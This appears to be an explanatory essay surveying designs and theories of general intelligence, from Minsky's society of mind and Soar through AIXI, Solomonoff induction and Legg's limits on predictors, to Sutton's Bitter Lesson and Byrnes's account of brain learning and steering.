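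Minsky called the smallest parts of a mind agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent named Builder switches on three others: Begin chooses a place, Add puts on another block, and End decides when the tower is high enough. Add in turn relies on agents that find a block, get it and put it on top. Builder only turns other agents on and off, so the skill of building belongs to the whole group rather than to Builder alone.

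The book is hard to test. It consists of 270 short essays without experiments, equations or data, as the blogger dyb (2026) points out in *minsky society of mind at 40*.

Minsky later arranged his agents, which he now called resources, into six levels. In *Levels of Mental Activities*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) explains them with a story about Joan, who is crossing a street on her way to deliver a report. Turning her head at a sound is an instinctive reaction, and her response to seeing a car coming is a learned reaction. Choosing between running across and going back takes deliberation, and thinking about that decision later is reflective. Her worry about being late is self-reflective because it involves her own plans. At the highest level, which Minsky calls self-conscious, she measures herself against her ideals by wondering what her friends would have thought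 of her.

The two lowest levels can work with rules like "if this happens, do that". Deliberation needs rules with a third part that predicts the result, such as "if in the street and you cross, then you may be injured". Joan can chain these rules together to compare possible futures without living through them. Minsky points out that she could hardly have learned the danger of cars by trial and error, because a mistake would probably have killed her.

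Chains of predictions quickly become too numerous to check. If each step offers two choices, a 20-step solution is one of 2^20 possible sequences, or about a million. Searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, ten steps each way, reduces this to 2 × 2^10 = 2,048, provided the backward search also has only two branches at each step. If Joan can guess a halfway point, she can split the problem again into four searches of five steps, with 4 × 2^5 = 128 sequences in all. Even trying fifty such guesses would take only 6,400 sequences. Minsky thought the important question was how people find good halfway points, and his answer was common sense and analogies with problems they have already solved. This is a good argument for needing a lot of knowledge, but a weaker one for needing many built-in mechanisms, because one mechanism could use all that knowledge.

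Minsky's design uses what he called Critics and Selectors for control. A Critic recognises a type of problem, including a problem inside the mind such as being stuck, and a Selector responds by turning some resources on and others off. *Adult Emotions*, another part of the same work, describes how such a machine can switch itself to a different way of thinking. Minsky's student Push Singh built a similar program, EM-ONE, in which two simulated robots put together a table and repaired their plans when something went wrong. Nobody built all six levels, and Minsky conceded that the distinction between reflective and self-reflective thinking was probably unnecessary.

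### Sloman's three layers

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, divided much the same functions into three layers. The reactive layer responds to whatever is happening now. The deliberative layer can represent things that aren't present, so it can compare several actions before any of them happens. The third layer, which he called meta-management, monitors the mind's processes and tries to redirect them.

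All three layers run at the same time, and none is permanently in control. Sloman also proposed a fast alarm system that can interrupt everything else. If someone planning a route through a wood sees a snake, the alarm interrupts her planning and she jumps back before thinking about it. Ten minutes later she may notice that she is still thinking about the snake and try to return to the map, which is an example of meta-management. She may fail, and Sloman used this kind of partial loss of control over attention to explain long-lasting emotions such as grief.

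He meant the three layers as a way to compare possible minds. He thought an insect might have only the reactive layer, but he expected humans to have all three, with many different mechanisms in each. This put him closer to Minsky than to anyone hoping for a single principle. His group built a programming toolkit for such designs, along with a simulated nursemaid that had to look after several small robots at once and decide which problem to attend to, but the group never built anything like the full human version.

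Ortony, Norman and Revelle mention Sloman's and Minsky's models as elaborate examples of the same general approach. They propose three levels, called reactive, routine and reflective. The routine level mostly handles well-practised behaviour instead of deliberation. These authors agree that some mental processes supervise others, but not on how many levels there are or where one ends and the next begins. The number of levels in such a model is therefore poor evidence of how many separate things a designer would have to build.

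### One cycle and a lot of knowledge

Soar is a layered design with few fixed parts. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing it in the early 1980s. Rosenbloom describes the original idea as a combination of rules, problem solving and one learning method, which they called chunking.

Soar does everything by repeating one decision cycle. The program first reads its input into a working memory. All the rules that match the contents of this memory then apply at once, and some of them propose next actions or rank the proposed actions. A fixed procedure then picks one action, and other rules carry it out.

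Suppose a Soar program controls a delivery robot that has reached a junction. One rule proposes going left and another proposes going right, but no rule determines which is better. Soar treats this as a new problem and starts the same cycle on it, perhaps by simulating each turn to see where it leads. If going left leads to the right address, chunking stores a new rule that selects left in this situation. The next time, the robot turns left without having to solve the problem again. Soar thus has levels, since solving one problem can require solving another beneath it, but the same cycle runs at every level.

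In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere proposed what is now called the Common Model of Cognition, a summary of the features that several cognitive architectures had come to share. It has a working memory, one long-term memory for facts and another for skills, and parts for perception and movement. The model runs in cycles, which take about 50 milliseconds each in people, so a person can make about twenty elementary choices per second. In the model, planning and understanding other people come from long sequences of cycles that draw on the right knowledge, not from special modules.

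Even if the fixed mechanism is small, somebody or something has to supply the knowledge, which can be extensive. In a 1997 military exercise, a Soar program flew simulated combat aircraft using more than 5,000 rules that people had written by hand. Soar itself also became more complex over the years. Its developers added reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and separate memories for facts and past events, although Rosenbloom recalls an early hypothesis that chunking could serve as a general learning mechanism.

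Rosenbloom's more recent architecture, Sigma, makes the parts even harder to count. Its lower layer calculates with networks of probabilities and implements the cognitive architecture above it. Some abilities that belong to the fixed machinery in the Common Model, such as one kind of memory for facts, appear in Sigma only in a third layer, which consists of skills and knowledge. Whether an ability is built in therefore depends on the design. Rosenbloom still counts Sigma as an example of the simple style, because a few general mechanisms produce most of its abilities.

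### The smallest set of parts

Gashler, Kindle and Smith (2015), in *A Minimal Architecture for General Cognition*, asked directly how few parts would be enough. Their answer, MANIC, has three models that learn and one planning procedure. The program stores its beliefs about the world at time *t* as a list of numbers, v_t. The transition model *f* predicts the next beliefs from the present ones and an action u_t:

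v_{t+1} = f(v_t, u_t)

The observation model *g* converts beliefs into the image the camera should show, and can also work in reverse. The contentment model *h* scores each state. The planner keeps a set of possible action sequences, uses *f* to predict their results and *h* to score them, then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is most content when the floor is clean. If its battery is low, a plan to keep cleaning may score well for a few minutes and then badly, when the robot stops in the middle of the room. Going to the charger first gets a better overall score. Nobody has to write a rule about charging, as long as *f* has learned what happens to batteries and *h* has learned that a robot with an empty battery can't clean.

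"A Minimal Architecture for General Cognition" compares MANIC with two simpler designs. The first chooses actions only from what it currently sees, so it fails whenever two situations look the same but call for different actions. The second adds a memory, which is enough in theory because a large enough network can approximate any suitable rule for updating beliefs and any rule for choosing actions. But a teacher would have to show this program the right action for every situation, and it could never become better than the teacher. MANIC's extra parts let it learn how the world works by watching, so it needs a teacher only for its goals.

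This comparison shows why proving that a few parts are "sufficient" establishes so little. Gashler and colleagues prove that the right *f*, *g* and *h* could produce general cognition, but not that any known procedure would find them. The simpler memory design passes the same theoretical test, and they reject it because it would be too hard to train. The difficult part of MANIC is finding *f*, *g* and *h*, especially the observation model, for which they recommend deep neural networks.

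### LeCun's world model

The neural network researcher Yann LeCun proposed a similar design in 2022, made up of six modules. One interprets sensory input, a world model predicts what would follow from an action, a cost module scores the predicted result, and an actor searches for actions with low scores. The other two are a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the other modules for each task. The world model corresponds to MANIC's transition model, and the cost module to its contentment model.

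LeCun's main disagreement with the earlier design would be about what to predict. MANIC learns by comparing the camera picture it expected with the one it gets. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why LeCun thinks this works badly for video. A language model can list a probability for every possible next word because the number of words is limited. But even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 dots can take 2^256 forms, or about 10^77, and most of the details in a real video are unpredictable. LeCun compares the problem to predicting the pressure of a gas, which physicists can do from its temperature and volume without knowing where any molecule is. He therefore trains one network to produce a simplified description of the scene and another to predict how that description will change. The training has to prevent the first network from giving the same description of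 everything, which would make prediction trivial.

The layers in LeCun's design are levels of prediction. A low level predicts the near future in detail, and each higher level drops some of the detail so that it can look further ahead. To plan a trip to another city, one might first decide to take a train, then work out how to get to the station, and finally decide where to put one's feet. LeCun wants machines to learn what belongs on each level. He would design a handful of modules by hand and leave most of the complexity to learning, an approach much closer to MANIC than to Minsky's.

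Parts of LeCun's design have been built. In 2025 Meta, where he was then chief AI scientist, released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen. But it made predictions at only one level. By early 2026 LeCun was executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and said he was putting all his efforts into systems that learn abstract descriptions and predict with them. He told Manyika that the field still needed a few conceptual breakthroughs, and called the question of how a machine would know which level to use for a problem "a different story". His design therefore still left open how control passes between levels, which Brooks had settled with a simple rule for replacing messages.

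He also objects to the word "general" in "general intelligence", although he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain.

### Two taxonomies from July 2026

More recent authors have used layers to list what a general intelligence must be able to do, without explaining how to build one. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the abilities of large language models into 14 areas on three layers. Perception, attention and memory are at the bottom. Language, reasoning, emotion and understanding other minds are in the middle, and the top includes planning, creativity and moral reasoning. The paper places an ability higher if it appears later in human development or seems to depend on other abilities, and gives more weight to dependence when the two criteria conflict.

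They then used AI models to label 15,934 research papers by the abilities studied. About 22 per cent dealt directly with the meaning of language and 21 per cent with reasoning, while six areas, including creativity and moral reasoning, each appeared in fewer than 2 per cent. These figures show what researchers have been working on, but not whether planning in a language model depends on the abilities in the lower layers. Fang and colleagues say that their scheme is neither a benchmark nor a description of how the models work inside.

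They suggest testing this by training a model on a lower ability to see whether a higher one improves, or by training two models in different orders and comparing them. They also note that language models can do well on difficult reasoning problems while making mistakes in counting, which people find easy. This casts some doubt on the layers, because it would be surprising if the models' higher abilities rested on the same foundations as ours.

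In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) makes the stronger claim that no single advance in AI design, and no amount of scaling up alone, can produce general intelligence. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements in eight groups and examines six closely: connecting symbols to things in the world, reasoning about causes, having a body, passing on culture, taking part in institutions, and dealing with other people's incentives. He reaches his conclusion by arguing that these belong to different sciences and that none of them reduces to another.

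His reason comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Money can consist of coins, shells or entries in a computer, so no law of physics applies to all and only the things that are money, and economics needs its own concepts. Bakshi thinks the same applies to his requirements. But even if economics doesn't reduce to physics, a student can learn both with the same brain. Similarly, one training procedure might teach a machine about causes and incentives, even if no single theory covers both. Fodor's argument is about explanations, so Bakshi needs a separate argument about learning.

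Unlike Fang and colleagues, Bakshi states in advance what would prove him wrong. He makes five predictions, one of which is that progress in connecting symbols to the world won't carry over to reasoning about causes. He would drop that prediction if scores on the two kinds of test had a rank correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within the same year. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean both tests ranked the models in the same order.) Another prediction fails if a single innovation brings significant gains on three requirements from at least two of his levels, in a published comparison that two independent groups have reviewed.

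Bakshi doesn't carry out any of these tests. His closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark on which OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5 per cent in December 2024. On a harder version released in March 2025, similar models scored between a few per cent and about 20 per cent. He takes this as a small demonstration that gains don't transfer, but his scores stop in 2025. Both versions also consist of abstract puzzles, so the drop gives little evidence about whether progress in reasoning carries over to bodies, cultures or institutions.

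## Whether mathematics allows a simple universal intelligence

Bakshi lists 23 separate requirements for general intelligence, but the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has defined an ideal general intelligence in one line of mathematics. His definition rests on the idea that optimal intelligence may be "nothing more than optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making" (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011). An agent would have to predict the results of each possible action and then choose the action with the best results. If a short formula covers both prediction and choice, it's less obvious why a mind should need many designed parts.

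### Predicting with every program at once

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff supplied the method of prediction in 1964. He treated every program that could have printed the data as a possible explanation of them. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−length, where the length is in bits, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. When new data arrive, the method discards the programs that printed something else. To predict the next digit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with that of the programs that print 1.

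Suppose a tiny language has only four programs:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 bits | 32/256 | 0000000… |
| Repeat 01 | 4 bits | 16/256 | 0101010… |
| Repeat 011 | 5 bits | 8/256 | 0110110… |
| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0101111… |

All four programs print 0 first. The last three print 1 next, and they hold 25 of the 57 units of weight, so the method gives 1 a probability of 44 per cent. If the second digit is 1, "print 0 forever" is ruled out. Of the remaining 25 units, 17 belong to programs that print 0 next, which gives 0 a probability of 68 per cent. After 0101, only "repeat 01" and the longest program are left, with 16 units and 1 unit respectively, so the method gives 0 a probability of 94 per cent. If the fifth digit is 1 instead, only the longest program remains.

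Solomonoff's full method uses a universal machine, U, which can run any program at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a version for agents that act. Without the actions, it becomes

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x.

The probability that a 1 comes next is ξ(x followed by 1) divided by ξ(x).

Suppose the predictor always chooses the digit with more weight behind it. If the shortest program that generates the digits has K bits, the predictor makes at most K mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever. The total weight is at most 1 at the start, and each mistake eliminates at least half of what remains, so at most 2^−m is left after m mistakes. But the shortest correct program has weight 2^−K and is never eliminated, so m cannot exceed K. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar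 bound for computable processes that involve chance. The expected squared errors add up to at most a fixed multiple of the process's complexity, however long it runs.

### AIXI

Hutter added decisions in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, published in 2000, and called the resulting agent AIXI. At step t, it chooses the action

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_t + … + r_m] Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^−|q|

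The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a possible world, and |q| is its length. The machine U runs q with the agent's actions, a_1 to a_m, as input, and q outputs the agent's percepts, e_1 to e_m. Every percept e includes a reward r, a number that measures success. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that fit both the agent's past and one imagined future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future, from now until the agent's last step, m. The other sums run over percepts, which the agent can't choose. The formula takes the maximum at each later step because the agent can choose its action there. "Argmax" gives the action that begins the best plan.

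Suppose AIXI has two levers, and only two programs fit its experience so far. In both, the left lever gives half a point per pull. The right lever gives nothing according to the first program, which has a weight of 2/64, and one point per pull according to the second, which has a weight of 1/64. The chance that the right lever gives a point is therefore one in three. With one pull left, AIXI should pull the left lever, since half a point is better than an expected third of a point. With ten pulls left, staying with the left lever earns 5 points. If AIXI tries the right lever first, it has a one in three chance of getting a point, in which case it keeps pulling that lever and earns 10 points in total. Otherwise it goes back to the left lever and earns 4.5. The average is about 6.3 points, so AIXI tries the right lever without needing a separate rule that tells it to explore.

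Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states more exactly what mathematicians have proved. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the reward is averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, for instance because it already knows the rules. Hutter and Shane Legg, then his doctoral student, proposed this weighted average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the highest score by definition.

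No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without printing their next digit, and no general method can identify all of them, so the agent could never determine when it had finished adding up the weights. Its estimates would improve as it ran more programs for longer, but it couldn't determine how far off they still were. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions also need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for building an engine, and they acknowledge that the theory hasn't been the main source of progress in AI.

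AIXI is therefore only a short definition of universal intelligence, and the case for simplicity still needs a short program that runs.

### A sequence to defeat any predictor

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, looked for a simple universal program in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), but required it only to predict sequences. He allowed it unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the program eventually stopped making mistakes in predicting it.

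He proved that for every computable predictor, there is a sequence it gets wrong at every step. For example, take a predictor that always predicts the more common digit so far, or 0 if there is a tie. We can build such a sequence by always writing the digit it doesn't predict. It first predicts 0, so we write 1. Now 1 is more common, so it predicts 1 and we write 0. That makes a tie, so it predicts 0 and we write 1 again. The result is the simple alternating sequence 101010….

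The same trick works on much better predictors. A program can run any computable predictor and print the opposite of each prediction. This program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor, so the sequence it prints is hardly more complex than the predictor. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help, because the program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and always print the less likely digit. The trick doesn't work on Solomonoff's ideal method, but only because no program can compute that method's predictions.

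A predictor that learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would also have a complexity below n, and so would be one of those it was supposed to learn. Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits and follows one that fits the data. It must also contain the number of those programs that print forever, which determines when the predictor can stop waiting for the others. That number takes about n bits to write down, and no general method can compute it.

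Once n is large enough, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even though such predictors exist. If there were such a proof, a program could find it by searching through all possible proofs, and then print the predictor. The program would only need to contain the rules of proof and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down, so it would be a very short description of the predictor. But we have just seen that any such predictor needs about n bits, which is a contradiction for large n. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Legg put the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of machine and proof system. He concluded that research on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

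### What Legg's theorem leaves open

Legg's theorem shows that no short program can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. The theorem still allows a short program that learns well in our world, where few things resemble the sequences in his proof. Each of those sequences comes from a program that contains a copy of the predictor and always outputs something other than what the copy predicts. Weather and grammar aren't produced this way. A human opponent with a copy of the program might produce such a sequence, but people would be just as vulnerable to someone who could predict their guesses. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, Legg's argument applies to the brain too, yet we don't usually conclude that people lack general intelligence.

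However, Legg also proved that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all large enough n. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits so far. Sequences that require a complex predictor must therefore be extremely slow to compute, and we may never encounter one.

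This predictor is far too slow to use, though. After 50 digits, it has to run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, or roughly 5 × 10^30 steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 160,000 years. But every fast predictor fails on some sequence that can be computed nearly as fast as the predictor runs. Cryptographers rely on something similar when they design short programs whose output should look random to anyone without the key. So there will always be sequences that a short, fast program can't predict, and mathematics alone doesn't determine whether they include any we care about.

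The theorem also places no restriction on where a predictor's complexity comes from. In a trained network, much of it can come from data, as it did in Karpathy's *microgpt*. Some researchers now train networks on the output of randomly chosen programs, with limits on length and running time, hoping to approximate Solomonoff's method. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* contains a proof that a predictor keeps a finite error bound if its average loss is close enough to the ideal. Whether training brings a network that close is an experimental question, much as Legg expected.

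### Simple in which language?

Everything so far depends on the choice of machine or programming language. *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, gives the example of the first 100 Fibonacci numbers. A single call prints them in a language with a built-in Fibonacci function, but in a language without one, the programmer has to write out the method, so the same numbers count as more complex.

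The choice of language has a limited effect on prediction. Changing the language alters an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages, so it adds at most one mistake per bit of the translator to the bound for Solomonoff's predictor. A million-bit translator would still be a serious problem for anyone with only a thousand observations.

For an agent that acts, the damage can be permanent. Suppose we choose a language in which a very short program, with a weight of 16/64, describes a third possible world for the agent with two levers. In this world the left lever still gives half a point, but an agent that pulls the right lever gets no points from then on. Ten pulls of the left lever still earn 5 points, while trying the right lever now earns only 1 point on average, so the agent keeps pulling the left lever. It therefore never sees evidence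 against the third program and never finds out whether the right lever gives more.

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable way of behaving, there is a universal Turing machine that makes AIXI stick to it unless the expected rewards fall very low. They call the prior that causes this a "dogmatic prior". On some machines, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible intelligence score, and an AIXI built with the wrong machine can score close to the lowest. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of machine.

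Forcing the agent to explore more can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent that eventually does well on average whatever the machine, but it has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be harmful or dangerous. AIXI's one-line formula thus leaves out at least one thing a designer would have to get right, the agent's initial assumptions.

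In an earlier paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Bennett goes further and argues that there is no objective complexity at all. For example, suppose a world has four possible states, and the word "a" is true in states 1, 2 and 4, while "b" is true in 1, 3 and 4. Describing the situation "state 1 or 4" takes both words, but if we add a word "c" that is true in exactly those two states, one word is enough. With a separate word for every set of states, every statement has an equivalent of length one, and all behaviours are equally simple.

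Bennett thinks a learner should prefer weak rules to short ones. A rule is weak if it excludes as little as possible while still fitting the examples. In his experiments, programs had to learn binary addition and multiplication from examples, and preferring weak rules led to correct generalisation 1.1 to 5 times as often as preferring short ones. He thinks short rules usually succeed because real vocabularies are finite, so programmers and natural selection give short forms to the rules that are useful in the most situations, which tend to be weak.

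His proof measures complexity in words, but Kolmogorov complexity is measured in bits. A world with 100 states has 2^100 sets of states, and a language with a word for each set would need about 100 bits per word to tell them apart. There are only 2^k strings of k bits, so in any language most objects have no short program. Changing the language can change which objects are simple, but most will still be complex. Bennett's proof that weak rules are best also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and real tasks may not be.

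I think his more useful point is that a program does nothing without something to run it. He describes software as a state of hardware, which obeys physics, and he objects to treating a mind as software that can be judged apart from its machine and surroundings. Karpathy's 200-line program, for instance, is short partly because Python already provides much of what it needs, although the Python interpreter didn't supply what the network learned about names.

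### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that mathematics rules out artificial general intelligence, whether its design is simple or complex. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning as follows. The human brain is a complex system, and the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. That requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. No such model of a complex system is possible, so a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible too.

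They call a system complex, roughly, if no model can predict it well enough for engineering, which is a different sense from Simon's or Kolmogorov's. Such a system's behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, and averages over time or space lose essential information. Small errors in a model grow exponentially. Turbulence is one of their simplest examples, and language is one of the most important. They thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any conversation.

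Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replies that they never prove the impossibility. They compare their claim to the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable, but they support it with a survey of current mathematical methods and the opinions of famous physicists that no revolutionary new methods will come. This shows at most that nobody currently knows how to model a brain exactly.

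Rapaport also denies that anyone needs to. He argues that a machine only has to perform within the range of human ability, and may do so by methods quite unlike a brain's. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who concludes that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. People also act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes. A balloonist, for example, doesn't track every atom of the gas in the balloon, and would fly worse if she tried.

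A simple equation supports his reply. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it at each step with 4x(1 − x). An error in x roughly doubles per step on average, so an initial error of one in a million makes the prediction useless after about 20 steps. Yet a program that behaves in the same erratic way is easy to write, because the rule is one line long. Being unable to predict a particular system doesn't prevent us from building another of the same kind.

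Rapaport himself doubted in 2023 that statistical learning would be enough on its own, and he thought ChatGPT only appeared to understand language. Since then AI systems have gone far beyond conversation. Genewein and colleagues mention several results from 2026, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. An AI system also proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up in finite time. It proved this new result about fluids, which are Landgrebe and Smith's own example, without having to predict any actual flow.

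These systems don't emulate a brain, so the third step of the argument, that emulation is the only way, is false for a wide range of intellectual work. Landgrebe and Smith could still point out that no AI system matches people at everything. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, working with very long contexts and robust planning as current weaknesses. But Landgrebe and Smith's argument doesn't single out these abilities. It equally implies that AI systems couldn't hold a competent conversation, which they now can.

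## The case for a simple learning procedure with complex results

Legg's theorem does not rule out a short program that learns well in our world and gets its complexity from data. The best-known argument for building AI this way is historical rather than mathematical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computing power have worked best in the end, by a large margin.

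He thinks the same thing keeps happening. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and gives them some satisfaction, but after a while the program stops improving. Meanwhile, computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually someone overtakes the experts with a more general method that uses far more computation.

The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching through a massive number of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force wasn't a general strategy. About twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, where programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods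 in a competition in the 1970s. Vision researchers designed detectors for edges and simple shapes, but have since replaced them with networks that learn their own.

Sutton agrees with Yudkowsky that the finished system is complex, and calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". But he thinks our ideas about space, objects and other agents are complicated because the outside world is, so nobody could ever finish programming them by hand. He argues that designers should build in only the methods that can discover such ideas, mainly search and learning.

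Each of his examples is a single task. They are good evidence that learning and search beat handwritten knowledge at chess or speech recognition, but weaker evidence that one procedure could learn everything. They also don't show how much design went into the winning programs.

### What designers still put in

Brooks, who built the wandering robots, addressed that last point six days later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people were still building in knowledge, but in a different place. His first example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising pictures. People designed it to apply the same small filter to every part of a picture, so it can recognise a cat in the corner as easily as one in the middle.

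Applying the same small filter across a whole picture greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. Suppose one layer turns a picture of 100 by 100 dots into another of the same size. If every output dot had a separate weight for every input dot, the network would have to learn 10,000 × 10,000 weights, or 100 million. A filter of 3 by 3 dots has only nine weights. Brooks thought that learning would take many orders of magnitude more resources if the network also had to learn that objects can appear anywhere.

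Sutton had already allowed for convolution, though, and "use the same filter everywhere" is a very short instruction. Brooks was counting human ingenuity, which differs from program length because a rule that fits on one line can take decades to find.

Brooks's point about training data is harder to answer. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he says, because they know that stop signs are red, and they can recognise red in different kinds of light. Engineers could collect more labelled pictures until the network learned this too, but then they would be putting their knowledge into the labels instead of the code. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, a big set of labels can easily contain more information than the program that learns from it.

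Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, so nobody has to prepare each lesson for them, although engineers still choose and filter the text.

Brooks also objected to how much data and power neural networks used. They could need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. A short procedure can require an enormous amount of computation, as Legg's predictor did, so high power use isn't evidence against simplicity. The difference in examples is more interesting because it suggests that people have something those networks lacked, which could be a large stock of inborn knowledge or just a better way of learning.

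### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), published on the website Less Wrong, opposed Tooby and Cosmides's modular view that the mind has many specialised, evolved programs, such as those for recognising faces and choosing mates. Cannell proposed that people learn all their significant mental algorithms during their lives.

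Cannell's universal learning machine starts with a set of initial preferences among possible programs, a measure of success, and a procedure for finding better programs. At first, it contains a small amount of code for learning and a large memory full of random noise. As it gains experience, it fills this memory with programs of its own, and it can also improve the way it learns. He counts AIXI as one formal version of the idea, although he calls it "dumb as a rock in any practical sense". He also warns that a practical machine would be too complex to describe in a few lines of mathematics.

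Cannell thinks the inborn part of the brain consists of the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He expects it to be small partly because the genome has little room for it, and partly because evolution finds short solutions much more easily than long ones. A larger brain doesn't need longer genetic instructions, since the instructions can repeat the same pattern. He estimates that the first visual area of the human cortex has 200 million neurons, but sees no reason to think its initial design is more complex than that of any other area.

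Cannell accepts that adult brains have specialised areas. He thinks they specialise because of the signals they receive, and his evidence includes experiments with rewired ferret brains.

The hypothesis is hard to refute by finding things that people can't learn. Cannell says a brain, like an old computer, could be general-purpose and still too slow to finish some tasks within a human lifetime. He similarly attributes many errors of judgement to people not having had enough time or motivation to learn to avoid them. He thinks a better test is whether learning during one lifetime can find complicated algorithms from scratch or can only adjust algorithms that evolution has supplied.

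He admits that one can always "smuggle in" inborn abilities through the initial preferences. If those preferences had to contain much about faces, grammar and other people, his machine would be hard to distinguish from the modular mind he rejects.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, also thinks that most of the brain learns from scratch, but he focuses more on how it learns the right things. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised in January 2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. Its outputs are useless at first, and it might make an animal twitch at random. Byrnes gives four kinds of evidence for this in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, including data from newborns.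 The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, doesn't learn from scratch.

The steering part contains many specific rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and Byrnes compares it to the sections of a company's software that deal with particular tax forms. Some of these rules reward the learning part, for example when a hungry animal finds food. A squirrel and a person can have roughly similar learning algorithms and still learn very different things, because a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts and a person's rewards social success.

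The cortex and the brainstem each need their own visual system. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape may be a bird. Its cortex might learn to recognise such shapes, but genes can't determine in advance which neurons will learn this, so they can't connect those neurons to the escape reaction. A separate, inborn visual system in the brainstem solves this problem.

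It is less obvious how inborn rules could respond to things that people have to learn about. A scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, but her brainstem has no concept of a colleague. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk magazine essay on Byrnes's work, describes his proposal that the learning part contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. A baby laughs at tickling because inborn circuits detect a little danger in an otherwise safe situation. One Thought Assessor starts with inputs from many neurons, keeps those that help it predict laughter and weakens the rest. Years later, a joke can make the same person laugh, although genes don't encode what a joke is.

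Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors, each with its own signal from the steering part. Neuroscientists haven't confirmed the details. If he is right, evolution did much of its design work on what the brain rewards. The Asterisk essay applies the same idea to AI research, where engineers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have explored training signals much less.

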